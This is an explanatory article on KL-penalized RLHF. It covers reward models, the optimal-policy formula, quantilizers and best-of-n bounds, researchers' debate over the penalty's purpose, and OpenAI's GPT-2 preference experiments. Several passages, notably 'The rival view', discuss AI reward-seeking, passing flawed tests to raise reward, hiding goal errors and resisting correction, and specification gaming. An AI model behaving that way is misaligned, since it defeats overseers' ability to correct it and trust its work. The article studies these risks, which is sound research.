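# KL-regularized RLHF as mild approval optimization anchored to human imitation

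## How preference-trained assistants are made and what is claimed about them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts raters will prefer. The technique became widely known with OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022. Developers now use it as one part of a longer process called post-training.

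Before RLHF, a model has already learned to write by predicting a huge body of text, mostly written by people. During RLHF, a penalty usually discourages the model from behaving very differently than it did at the start. Some researchers conclude that the finished assistant still imitates human writing, adjusted slightly toward answers that raters like. Others expect the training to produce a system that pursues high ratings for their own sake. The two views lead to different predictions about what an assistant will do in situations that no rater judged.

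### The training pipeline

A developer first pretrains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and a note about the calendar of 2009. Web pages often read like this. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, answered with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

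In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still learns by imitation, token by token, but from a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of example answers to users' requests. This teaches it the question-and-answer format and the basics of following instructions.

Developers then build a reward model. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number that accounts for their choices. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two numbers fixes the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

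P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers' scores differ by one point, raters prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. The score measures appeal to raters, which may or may not correspond to accuracy. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a remark that the software developer Simon Willison republished in August 2024.

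Reinforcement learning is the last step. The language model, now called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. SFT shows the model a particular answer to copy. Here the model learns only which of its own answers did better, and so also what to avoid. From the score the trainer subtracts a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model. In the notation used here, the formula in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* is:

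objective = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a coefficient that the developer chooses. Researchers were already using the penalty on dialogue systems in 2017, before today's assistants existed.

RLHF is now only one part of post-training. Lambert describes three methods that developers combine: SFT, preference training (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code works. Claims about approval apply most directly to preference training.

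### What the penalty measures

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, averaged over the policy's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem and only two replies are possible, a candid one and a flattering one. The reference model gives the candid reply 80% of the time. After some training, the policy gives it 40% of the time. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 nats. If the policy always flatters, the divergence is ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61 nats.

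Now let the flattering reply earn a reward of 1 and the candid reply 0. The value of β decides how much flattery is worth buying:

| Share of flattering replies | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference model) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.61 | −0.61 | 0.84 |

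At β = 1, a moderate shift beats both extremes, and constant flattery is worse than no training. At β = 0.1, constant flattery is the best of the four. Both runs use a KL penalty, so one can infer little about how mild the training was from the presence of a penalty without also knowing β and the scale of the rewards.

The KL penalty averages over the policy's answers rather than the reference model's, a choice known as reverse KL. Trainers estimate it by sampling from the policy, as Lambert notes, because they can't sum over every possible answer. A policy that always gives the candid reply has stopped flattering entirely, but its divergence is only 0.22 nats. A policy that always gave a reply to which the reference model assigned a one-in-a-million chance would have a divergence of 13.8 nats. The penalty is therefore much larger for giving answers the reference model would almost never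 give than for dropping some of the answers it would.

### Approval-directed agents and mild optimization

The idea of an AI guided by approval is older than RLHF for language models. In the 2010s Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an agent, Arthur, who works for a human overseer, Hugh. At each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

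An agent with a goal of its own chooses actions for their results. If Arthur's goal were to win at chess, he would play the moves most likely to win, even if Hugh could not see their point. As an approval-directed agent, he plays the moves that Hugh would rate highly. The weaker of the two limits how well Arthur can play, and Christiano accepted that limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur merely does careless work, and he changes course as soon as Hugh's ratings change.

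The problem with choosing the highest-rated action is that Hugh will sometimes rate an action well because he has misunderstood it, and a thorough search for the top rating tends to find such actions. Christiano saw this problem and suggested letting approval govern Arthur's internal reasoning as well, so that Arthur would not look for Hugh's errors.

Christiano also helped to start RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he recalls that when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered running a first experiment with simulated feedback, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The plan was to build a version for language models afterward. Like Arthur, the assistants that eventually came out of this work are rewarded for how a rater judges the answer itself, and in the basic recipe nobody scores its later effects in the world. But their raters judge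 quickly, whereas Hugh was to think at length. Unlike Arthur, an ordinary RLHF policy samples its answer from a distribution that training has tilted toward approval, rather than comparing all possible answers.

That tilt can be described as mild optimization, which means improving a score by a limited amount instead of maximizing it, on the theory that the very highest scores often come from flaws in the scoring. The best-known formal version is the quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a trusted distribution and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. Its expected harm is then at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is probably safe, but a search for the most extreme apple may not be.

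### The mild-optimization view

RLHF with a KL penalty looks like mild optimization of approval. The reference model serves as the trusted distribution, and the penalty limits how far the policy can move from it to get a higher score. On this reading, engineers arrived at something close to a quantilizer by accident, because they kept the penalty mainly to stop models from producing gibberish.

The closest published view to this one is in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023). They treat a base model as a predictor of its training data and a prompt as a condition, so the model predicts what comes next in a document that begins with the prompt. Their "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" extends this to assistants by proposing that RLHF leaves the predictor in place and adds a further condition, roughly that the text is of a kind raters approve of, instead of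 creating an agent with its own aims. They were openly unsure of the hypothesis, but in *Interactions with other approaches*, a part of the same work, they argue that a KL penalty makes it more likely to hold.

The mild-optimization view bundles together three claims, and any of them can fail while the others stand:

- **Mildness:** the training objective asks for only a limited increase in approval.
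- **Closeness:** the model that comes out of training still behaves much like an imitator of human text.
- **Safety:** staying close to such an imitator makes the model less dangerous.

How mild the optimization is depends on the developer's settings. A small β makes it less mild, as the poem example shows. Mildness also fails if a developer runs several rounds of reinforcement learning and uses each round's model as the reference for the next, because the penalty then never measures the total distance from the original model.

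How close a trained model stays to its base model has to be measured, because mild optimization neither guarantees closeness nor is needed for it. *RL's Razor* compared models that had learned a new task through reinforcement learning with models that had learned it equally well through SFT. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tended to find solutions with a small KL divergence from the base model, even though many other solutions existed, while SFT could end up arbitrarily far away. So a model can stay close without much help from an explicit penalty. A small average divergence can also hide a large change on a prompt that matters. If training moves a model by 5 nats on one prompt in a thousand and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is 0.005 nats.

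RLHF models often give nearly the same answer every time, where a base model would give many. This effect, known as mode collapse, complicates the question of what counts as behaving like an imitator. Hubinger and colleagues take it as a sign that real RLHF departs from the idealized theory of conditioning, but they also point out that it need not make a model less human. Pretraining penalizes a model for failing to expect something a person wrote, so base models spread probability over many continuations and sometimes produce text that no person would write. Approval training pushes models toward a narrower range of answers that people find acceptable.

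The most direct attack on the safety claim comes from Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*. They describe all current leading language models as reinforcement learners tied by a KL penalty to a purely predictive model. This is too sweeping, since some newer training recipes omit the penalty, but their main result does not depend on it. They show that if the reference model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, rather than the person, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent. Roughly, a predictor that is unsure what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation must assign some probability to strange behavior, and a capable policy can adopt such behavior with only a small KL penalty. If they are right, a model could satisfy mildness and closeness and still act in ways the person never would.

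### What the model is anchored to

*Embedded Agency* asks where a quantilizer's trusted distribution is supposed to come from. For RLHF, the usual answer is "human imitation", which can mean several different things.

A base model learns to continue every kind of text in its training data, rather than to imitate any one person. Hubinger and colleagues compare that data to the output of a camera that records the world as it appears on the internet, after people have posted it and developers have scraped and filtered it. The data includes writing by honest experts and by swindlers, along with page headers and spam.

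The reference model in RLHF is usually the SFT model, not the base model, and it has already learned to imitate a selection of good answers. The KL penalty measures only how far the model moves from that starting point, so it doesn't penalize any changes between pretraining and the end of SFT.

The reference model may itself already be partly optimized for approval. OpenAI once trained models on outputs that scored well with human raters, a method called FeedME. Hubinger and colleagues judge this to be essentially the same as applying reinforcement learning directly, though it looks like ordinary imitation. A reference model made this way would already favor approved answers, so a low KL divergence from it would be weak evidence that optimizing for approval had little effect.

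The text is also no longer all written by humans. Web pages now include a good deal of AI writing, and developers deliberately use models to produce example answers. Lambert's textbook has a chapter on such synthetic data and on feedback from AI judges. A model that learns from an earlier assistant's answers is imitating a system that has already been through approval training. Hubinger and colleagues had another concern, that a model tuned on AI outputs might come to predict what an AI would say, and that these predictions could draw on the many stories people have written about AIs that turn on their makers.

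Even if a model only predicted text, it would still be unclear whose text it was predicting. Training for helpfulness might select for text by a helpful AI or by an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would earn the same ratings. The same uncertainty comes up in the persona selection model, the view that post-training selects and refines one of many characters learned in pretraining.

### The rival view

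The opposing view starts from what reinforcement learning selects for. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. If a few of the tests contain mistakes, an agent that wants to write correct code will fail them, while one that wants a high reward will pass them. The second agent will also write whatever the reward model scores highly, so training strengthens the tendencies behind its behavior more. Over many varied tasks, a general habit of working out what the grader will reward could be selected over a collection of narrower habits. The analysis also allows for other outcomes that score just as well, including a well-chosen collection of narrow habits and an agent that earns reward only as a means to some long-term end.

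Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, broadens the first possibility to include several related motives. Besides wanting reward, a model might want each of its actions reinforced, or want developers to choose it for deployment. These motives are not quite the same as wanting human approval, but they would often produce similar behavior when the reward comes from a model of human ratings. The essay reports signs of such motives in some current models. By May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* described misbehavior in current systems as "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly of this kind.

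The disagreement is partly about degree. *The behavioral selection model* grants that pretraining still heavily shapes current models, even after reinforcement learning. Many of them probably finish training without trying tricks that would have raised their reward, and training cannot strengthen behavior that never occurs. The paper expects imitation to matter less as developers optimize harder.

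One test it discusses would distinguish the two pictures more clearly. Developers could make a model a genuine and credible offer of high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A pure reward-seeker should accept, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an imitator of a conscientious assistant should decline. Redwood Research acknowledges that a model may not believe the offer, in which case a refusal reveals little about whether it seeks reward.

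## What the penalized objective asks for

Once a developer has fixed the reward model, the reference model and β, one policy scores higher on the RLHF objective than all others. For a given prompt, its probabilities are

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r(y)/β), then divides by Z. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however large its reward.

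### Deriving the best policy

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Now put this expression in place of the reward in the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The penalty is β times the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)), so the terms containing π_ref cancel, leaving

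objective(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. Every other policy falls short by β times its divergence from π*. Training with a KL penalty therefore amounts to trying to match a fixed target distribution, and Dymetman recommends thinking of it that way rather than as maximizing reward with a penalty attached.

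Suppose the reference model can give three answers, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 1) | Answer C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Best policy at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Best policy at β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.5 |

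At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the reference model's most common answer remains the most common, but only narrowly. At β = 0.25 they are 1, 55 and 2,981, and an answer that the reference model gave one time in twenty becomes by far the most common.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt has no effect, because it cancels when we divide by Z. This suits a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose scores have meaning only relative to one another. In such a model, e^(r_A − r_B) is the odds that a rater prefers A to B. If the trainer uses the scores without rescaling them, then at β = 1 the best policy's odds of giving A rather than B are the reference model's odds multiplied by the rater's odds of preferring A. At β = 0.25, the same preference has a much stronger effect, because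 the reference model's odds are multiplied by the fourth power of the rater's odds.

### Very strong and very weak penalties

The best policy approaches the reference model as β grows, because every multiplier approaches 1. As β shrinks toward zero, the best policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answer the reference model could give. In the example, answer C already has more than 99.9% of the probability at β = 0.1.

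As β goes to zero, if several answers tie for the highest reward, the best policy approaches a distribution that keeps only those answers, in the reference model's proportions. Dymetman works this out for rewards of 1 or 0, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a toy case with five answers, the reference model gives the three correct ones 10%, 22% and 18% of the time. The best policy approaches 20%, 44% and 36% for these and 0% for the two wrong ones. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, because one could produce it by running the reference model and discarding the wrong answers.

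Without the penalty (β = 0), a policy that always repeats the first correct answer scores as well as the filtered model, because both are always right. Any positive β puts the filtered model ahead, because it diverges from the base model by 0.7 nats, while the repeating policy diverges by 2.3.

Trained models often fail to keep this variety. Dymetman's explanation is that a neural network cannot represent every distribution, so training selects among imperfect ones, and a small β gives correctness far more weight than variety. In the toy case, one candidate is correct 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in their original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.06. A developer who lowers β to get more correct answers may therefore get a model that repeats a few of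 them.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximizing average reward. A KL penalty can only counteract this effect, and only if the developer tunes it carefully. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, so that outcomes tend to occur in proportion to their rewards. The penalty then only sets how close the policy stays to its reference.

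### The reward as evidence

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a hypothesis's probability after seeing evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the right way to understand RLHF. The reference model is the prior, e^(reward/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the best policy is the updated distribution. The mathematics was not new. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out in its own version of the proof that the same argument underlies variational inference, a standard method for approximating Bayesian updates.

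The argument starts with a trainer who maximizes reward alone. If one piece of text has the highest reward, the best policy produces that text every time. Better exploration or a reward that captures human preferences perfectly would not fix this, because the problem is in the objective. The forum version of the paper gives an example, adapted from earlier work by Khalifa and colleagues, of a model rewarded for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, but the model learned to mention Paris as often as possible.

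The KL penalty prevents this in two ways, which Korbak and colleagues make visible by folding it into the reward:

adjusted reward = r(y) + β · ln π_ref(y) − β · ln π(y)

The middle term favors answers that are likely under the reference model. The last term rewards variety by favoring answers that the policy itself rarely gives. Without it, the best policy would again give only one answer. In the three-answer example at β = 1, that answer would be A, even though raters like A least, because A's high probability under the reference model slightly outweighs the others' higher rewards.

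As an example of the Bayesian reading, suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a rater finds an answer acceptable. The reference model gives three answers 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and their probabilities of being acceptable are 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At β = 1, the best policy gives them 29%, 51% and 20% of the time. Showing each of the reference model's answers to a rater and keeping only the acceptable ones would produce the same proportions. At β = 0.25, the proportions become 0.1%, 24% and 76%, as if four independent raters all had to accept an answer.

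Any reward with a maximum allows a similar reading. One could sample from π* by having the reference model write answers until one is accepted, where each answer is accepted with probability e^((r − r_max)/β) and r_max is the highest reward. In the first example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the reference model would need about 4 attempts per accepted answer at β = 1 and about 18 at β = 0.25. The reference model writes every accepted answer, but these answers become less typical of it as the filter becomes stricter.

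This weakens the link between being a conditional of the reference model and being mild. A commenter on a chapter by Hubinger and colleagues guessed that developers in practice use penalties so weak that the result resembles an update on data in which every example appears 50 times. The number 50 may be wrong, but dividing β by 50 does raise the weight of the evidence to the fiftieth power. The result would still be the reference model conditioned on something like 50 raters in a row approving. Hubinger and colleagues describe training with no penalty as the extreme case, an infinite update that treats the reward as absolute truth.

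The condition may also be hard to put into words. They note that if the reward is 1 when a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, maximizing it is equivalent to conditioning on the picture containing a cat. But rewarding pictures that people find beautiful is as ambiguous as rewarding helpfulness, since the model might learn to predict a more beautiful world or the work of someone who wants a rater's approval. They suggest computing the reward as the log of a human's estimate of the probability that an answer has some definite property. Failing that, they recommend at least a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update.

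Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian reading partly because it separates choosing a target distribution from finding a way to sample from it. An assistant may behave badly because the target was wrong or because training failed to reach it, and the remedies differ. Korbak and colleagues also doubt that reinforcement learning is a good framework for the problem. They observe that maximizing reward without a KL term degrades models, while some methods that match a target distribution work well without being equivalent to reinforcement learning.

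They acknowledge that the theory offers little help in choosing β and did not explain a finding by Bai and colleagues that, during RLHF training, average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π* does produce this pattern in the simple case where rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is σ, the best policy's gain in average reward is σ · √(2 · KL). But this result is for the best policy at each β, and a model partway through training may not be one of these policies.

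### The dispute over the penalty's purpose

In 2022, several researchers debated the argument in comments under the forum version of the paper. Paul Christiano agreed that choosing a target and reaching it are separate problems, but he did not think the original distribution should have special status. He argued that a system should usually give the output that looks best given its beliefs, which involves no randomness. If a developer wants ten different answers, he thought, the reward should directly favor variety. He saw staying close to web text as a stopgap. He valued the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

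Evan Hubinger, lead author on *Conditioning Predictive Models*, disagreed. He thought it very important that RLHF produce a real conditional of the original model. He wrote that Christiano, unlike him, probably expected human feedback to become good enough even for tasks like telling the truth. If feedback stays flawed, keeping the model close to existing data protects against it exploiting the flaws. If the aim is a model that predicts the world well, there is also a principled reason to stay close to the data.

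Tomasz Korbak offered a practical argument on the same side. Web text may already reflect much of what people value, and if so, a reward model only has to judge text that resembles it, which is easier than judging arbitrary text. He added that a good Bayesian would not trust the reward model blindly. He attributed the remaining difference to what people want a language model to be. The original distribution may be valuable in itself to someone who wants a knowledgeable conversational partner, but only as a means to someone who wants a decision-maker.

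Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, thought the choice mattered little at the time, because developers were optimizing their models only slightly. He said a well-tuned run could drop the penalty, because proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual training algorithm, already limits how much the policy changes at each step. Korbak replied that such limits are implicit KL penalties and that one can still see them as updating a prior. Hubinger and colleagues later said they did not believe the formal result holds for these implicit limits, though they suspected the difference might be small in practice.

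Both sides want regularization, but they need different kinds. Keeping each version of the policy close to the last is enough for steady exploration and for giving the reward model time to catch up, however far the policy drifts in total. The Bayesian reading requires one fixed prior. The mild-optimization view depends on Hubinger's purpose for regularization rather than Christiano's, so a developer who follows Christiano's advice could train a good assistant to which the view does not apply.

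### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

Like the KL penalty, two other methods start from a trusted distribution and favor its higher-scoring samples. Comparing the three shows what kind of limit each one sets.

When a quantilizer picks from the top 1/n of its distribution, each action in that fraction becomes n times more likely, the others get probability zero, and the KL divergence is ln n. The divergence is 2.3 nats for the top tenth and 4.6 for the top hundredth. It is a little lower when one action straddles the cutoff.

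Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It needs no further training, and developers often use it as a baseline for RLHF. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. Researchers had long treated this expression as exact, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close when every answer is improbable, as long passages of text usually are, but it can otherwise be far off. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.7 nats, while at n = 100 the bound is 3.6.

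A quantilizer that picks from the top fifth gives the three answers with rewards 0, 1 and 2 0%, 75% and 25% of the time, respectively. Best-of-5 gives them 17%, 61% and 23% of the time. The quantilizer has a higher average reward, 1.25 against 1.06, but its divergence is about twice as large, 1.2 nats against 0.6.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) showed that best-of-n sampling gives essentially the optimal policy for KL-penalized RLHF with a transformed reward. If ties are rare, that reward is the logarithm of an answer's percentile rank among the reference model's answers, and β is 1/(n−1). The size of an answer's lead therefore doesn't matter, so an anomalous score of 50 counts the same as a score just above the runner-up's.

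Gui and colleagues also found that best-of-n achieves the best possible tradeoff between KL divergence and win rate, the chance of beating a single answer from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues show that the best-of-n win rate is at most n/(n+1), or about 91% for n = 10. When ties are rare, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of answers wins 95% of the time, but its divergence is 2.3 nats, compared with 1.4 for best-of-10. A quantilizer limited to 1.4 nats would win only about 88% of the time.

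### How much likelier a rare answer can become

If the danger lies in a rare and terrible answer, how much more often the new policy gives that answer may matter more for safety than the average divergence.

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1/n of its base distribution never makes an action more than n times as likely as it is under that distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves this directly from the definition. The same limit applies to best-of-n, because it can return an answer only if one of its n draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance on a single draw.

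For a KL-penalized policy, the cap on how much an answer's probability can grow depends on the rewards. The formula for π* multiplies that probability by e^(r/β)/Z, and Z cannot be smaller than e^(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest reward. The probability can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^((r_max − r_min)/β). With rewards between 0 and 2, this factor is 7.4 at β = 1, about 3,000 at β = 0.25, and 485 million at β = 0.1, which is too large to offer much protection. If rewards have no upper limit, there is no cap, which is a serious problem if the reward model sometimes makes very large errors.

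A KL budget, which only fixes the total divergence, gives no cap either. Take an answer that the reference model gives once in a billion times, and allow each method 10 nats:

| Method | Most that any answer's probability can grow | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion answer at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, top 1/n | n times | about 2 in 100,000 |
| Best-of-n | n times | about 6 in 100,000 |
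| KL penalty with bounded reward and fixed β | e^(reward range/β) times | depends on β and the range |
| KL budget alone | no cap | about 0.5 |

With ten nats of KL divergence, a quantilizer can sample from the top 1/22,026 of the distribution, since e^10 is about 22,026. This can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion output to about 2 in 100,000. For best-of-n sampling, ten nats correspond to an n of roughly 60,000.

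With only a budget, the policy can instead give the rare answer half the time and behave exactly like the reference model otherwise. The answer becomes 500 million times likelier, so its log ratio is about 20 nats. Every other output becomes half as likely, with a log ratio of −0.7. The divergence is the average of the two, 9.7 nats, which fits within the budget. Rarity provides surprisingly little protection. If the answer is one in a trillion rather than one in a billion, its highest possible probability at 10 nats falls only from 0.52 to 0.39, while a quantilizer's limit becomes a thousand times smaller.

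A policy would use its KL budget this way only if the rare answer scored well, but the required lead need not be large. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives a one-in-a-billion answer half the time if its reward is about 2.1 points higher than every other answer's. In a Bradley–Terry model, raters would prefer an answer with that lead 89% of the time. At β = 1, the required lead would be about 21 points.

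These figures describe what the objective permits. Training uses the policy's own samples, which would almost never include a one-in-a-billion answer, so a normal run could easily miss it. Training might still reach that answer gradually if a series of increasingly strange answers scored increasingly well. The calculation therefore doesn't show that RLHF models will learn to give such answers, but it does show that a modest KL divergence doesn't prove they can't.

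### Taylor's theorem and the trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Her central theorem, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, gives a general limit on a quantilizer's expected harm. Suppose every action causes some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score leaves out. The expected amount of this harm from a quantilizer that uses the top fraction q is then at most 1/q times the amount expected from the base distribution.

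The bound follows from the probability cap. Expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so if no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q and no cost is negative, the sum can't grow by more than 1/q either. The same reasoning covers best-of-n and KL-penalized policies with bounded rewards, though for KL-penalized policies the factor may be enormous. It does not work for a KL budget. If the one-in-a-billion answer does a million units of harm, the reference model's expected harm from it is 0.001 units. A quantilizer at 10 nats could raise that to 22 units, and a policy with only a 10-nat KL budget could raise it to about 500,000.

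Taylor also proved that no other method with an equally good guarantee earns a higher score. If a method makes some action much more likely, the hidden cost may lie in that action. The forum essay *When to use quantilization* explains why simple mixtures of imitation and reward have this problem. An agent that adds a reward score to a score for resembling human behavior, then takes the single best action, puts all of its probability on that action. The KL objective avoids this particular failure because its variety term keeps the best policy spread over many answers.

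The theorem depends on the base distribution having a low expected hidden cost. Carey states this condition in terms of a teacher, whose behavior must reflect anything important that the instructions leave out. The theorem also assumes that the score can greatly overrate actions but not greatly underrate them. If it can greatly underrate them but only slightly overrate them, Carey shows that either plain imitation or plain maximization has the best guarantee. If errors can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

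MIRI also mentions a problem with repeated decisions. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth ten times in a row could make some sequence of choices 10 billion times more likely than under its base distribution. For a language model, a limit on each token is therefore much weaker than the same limit on the whole answer.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the real aim. In one, a jumping robot was supposed to move forward, but its reward was how far it leaned. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained purely on the stated reward exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers substantially outperformed plain imitation only in the robot task, and only with the top 1% of the human demonstrations. In pinball, the one task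 where the theorem applied, they did somewhat worse than imitators. Carey's quantilizers were approximations learned from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, so they could fall short of the theory.

RLHF has a similar gap between the trusted distribution and the model that stands in for it. Suppose a careful person would give some harmful answer once in a million times, but a reference model trained on that person's writing gives it once in ten thousand. Best-of-100 sampling can make an answer at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference model, so this one could appear up to 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times the person's rate. Cohen and colleagues' objection to KL penalties starts from the same kind of gap.

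## OpenAI's early experiments, from GPT-2 to InstructGPT

OpenAI developed the recipe for its first assistants between 2019 and 2022. The models are obsolete, but the experiments are still a useful test of the mild-optimization view. The researchers trained models with and without the KL penalty, and with and without SFT first, and published samples of their outputs.

### Training GPT-2 on human comparisons

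In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a base model. In the style tasks, the model read a passage from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. Raters looked for happy writing in one task and vivid physical description in the other. In the summarization tasks, the model condensed CNN and Daily Mail articles, or Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, labeled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

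Raters chose the best of four outputs. Their choices were used to train a reward model, and PPO then trained the policy against it with a KL penalty. In most runs, the model had not been trained on example answers. The reference model was either GPT-2 or GPT-2 further trained on books, adjusted to favor its likelier words. The penalty therefore kept the policy close to a model that was much nearer to a plain predictor of human text than the SFT models that later became the usual reference.

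Runs with the same β sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference model. For the style tasks, the researchers therefore set a target divergence and let the software adjust β, raising it by up to 2% per step when the divergence was too high and lowering it when the divergence was too low. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for happy writing, or about 0.25 and 0.4 nats per token. Ten nats, the budget in the earlier comparison with quantilizers, allows a large departure from the reference model.

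Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It encourages variety, and it keeps the policy's outputs in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, it was also part of the definition of the task. Raters judged only the style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. This third purpose is closest to the mild-optimization view, because the reference model supplies qualities that nobody asked the raters to score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives only the first two purposes. Christiano later defended the penalty for similar reasons.

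The style tasks needed little feedback. After 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for happy writing and 86% for descriptive writing, and 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. In one test passage, three people walk up to a constable at a police station. The untuned model has them introduce themselves or ask for an officer, while the tuned model has the constable stand up and smile. Both continuations could come from an ordinary novel, so on these tasks RLHF does look like a nudge toward a kind of writing that the reference model already produced.

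### What the penalty preserved

To study the tradeoff between reward and distance, the researchers replaced the raters with a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used its log odds that a text was positive as the reward. Because the reward was known, they could estimate the best possible policy at each β by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them with the formula for π*. They used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to compare these estimates with trained policies.

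Reward rose as the allowed KL divergence increased, but the samples became less natural. After 2 million training episodes, the number used in most of the main experiments, the policies got clearly less reward than the best possible policy with the same divergence. Much longer training closed most of the gap. When a policy is only partway through training, some of its KL divergence from the reference model therefore comes from changes that did not increase approval.

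With no penalty, the policy produced gibberish. It continued three unrelated passages with the same text, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated such text 99.97% likely to be positive. In another run, the researchers kept only one of Korbak and colleagues' two terms, the bonus for variety, and left out the pull toward the reference model. The policy scored equally well and wrote more varied gibberish.

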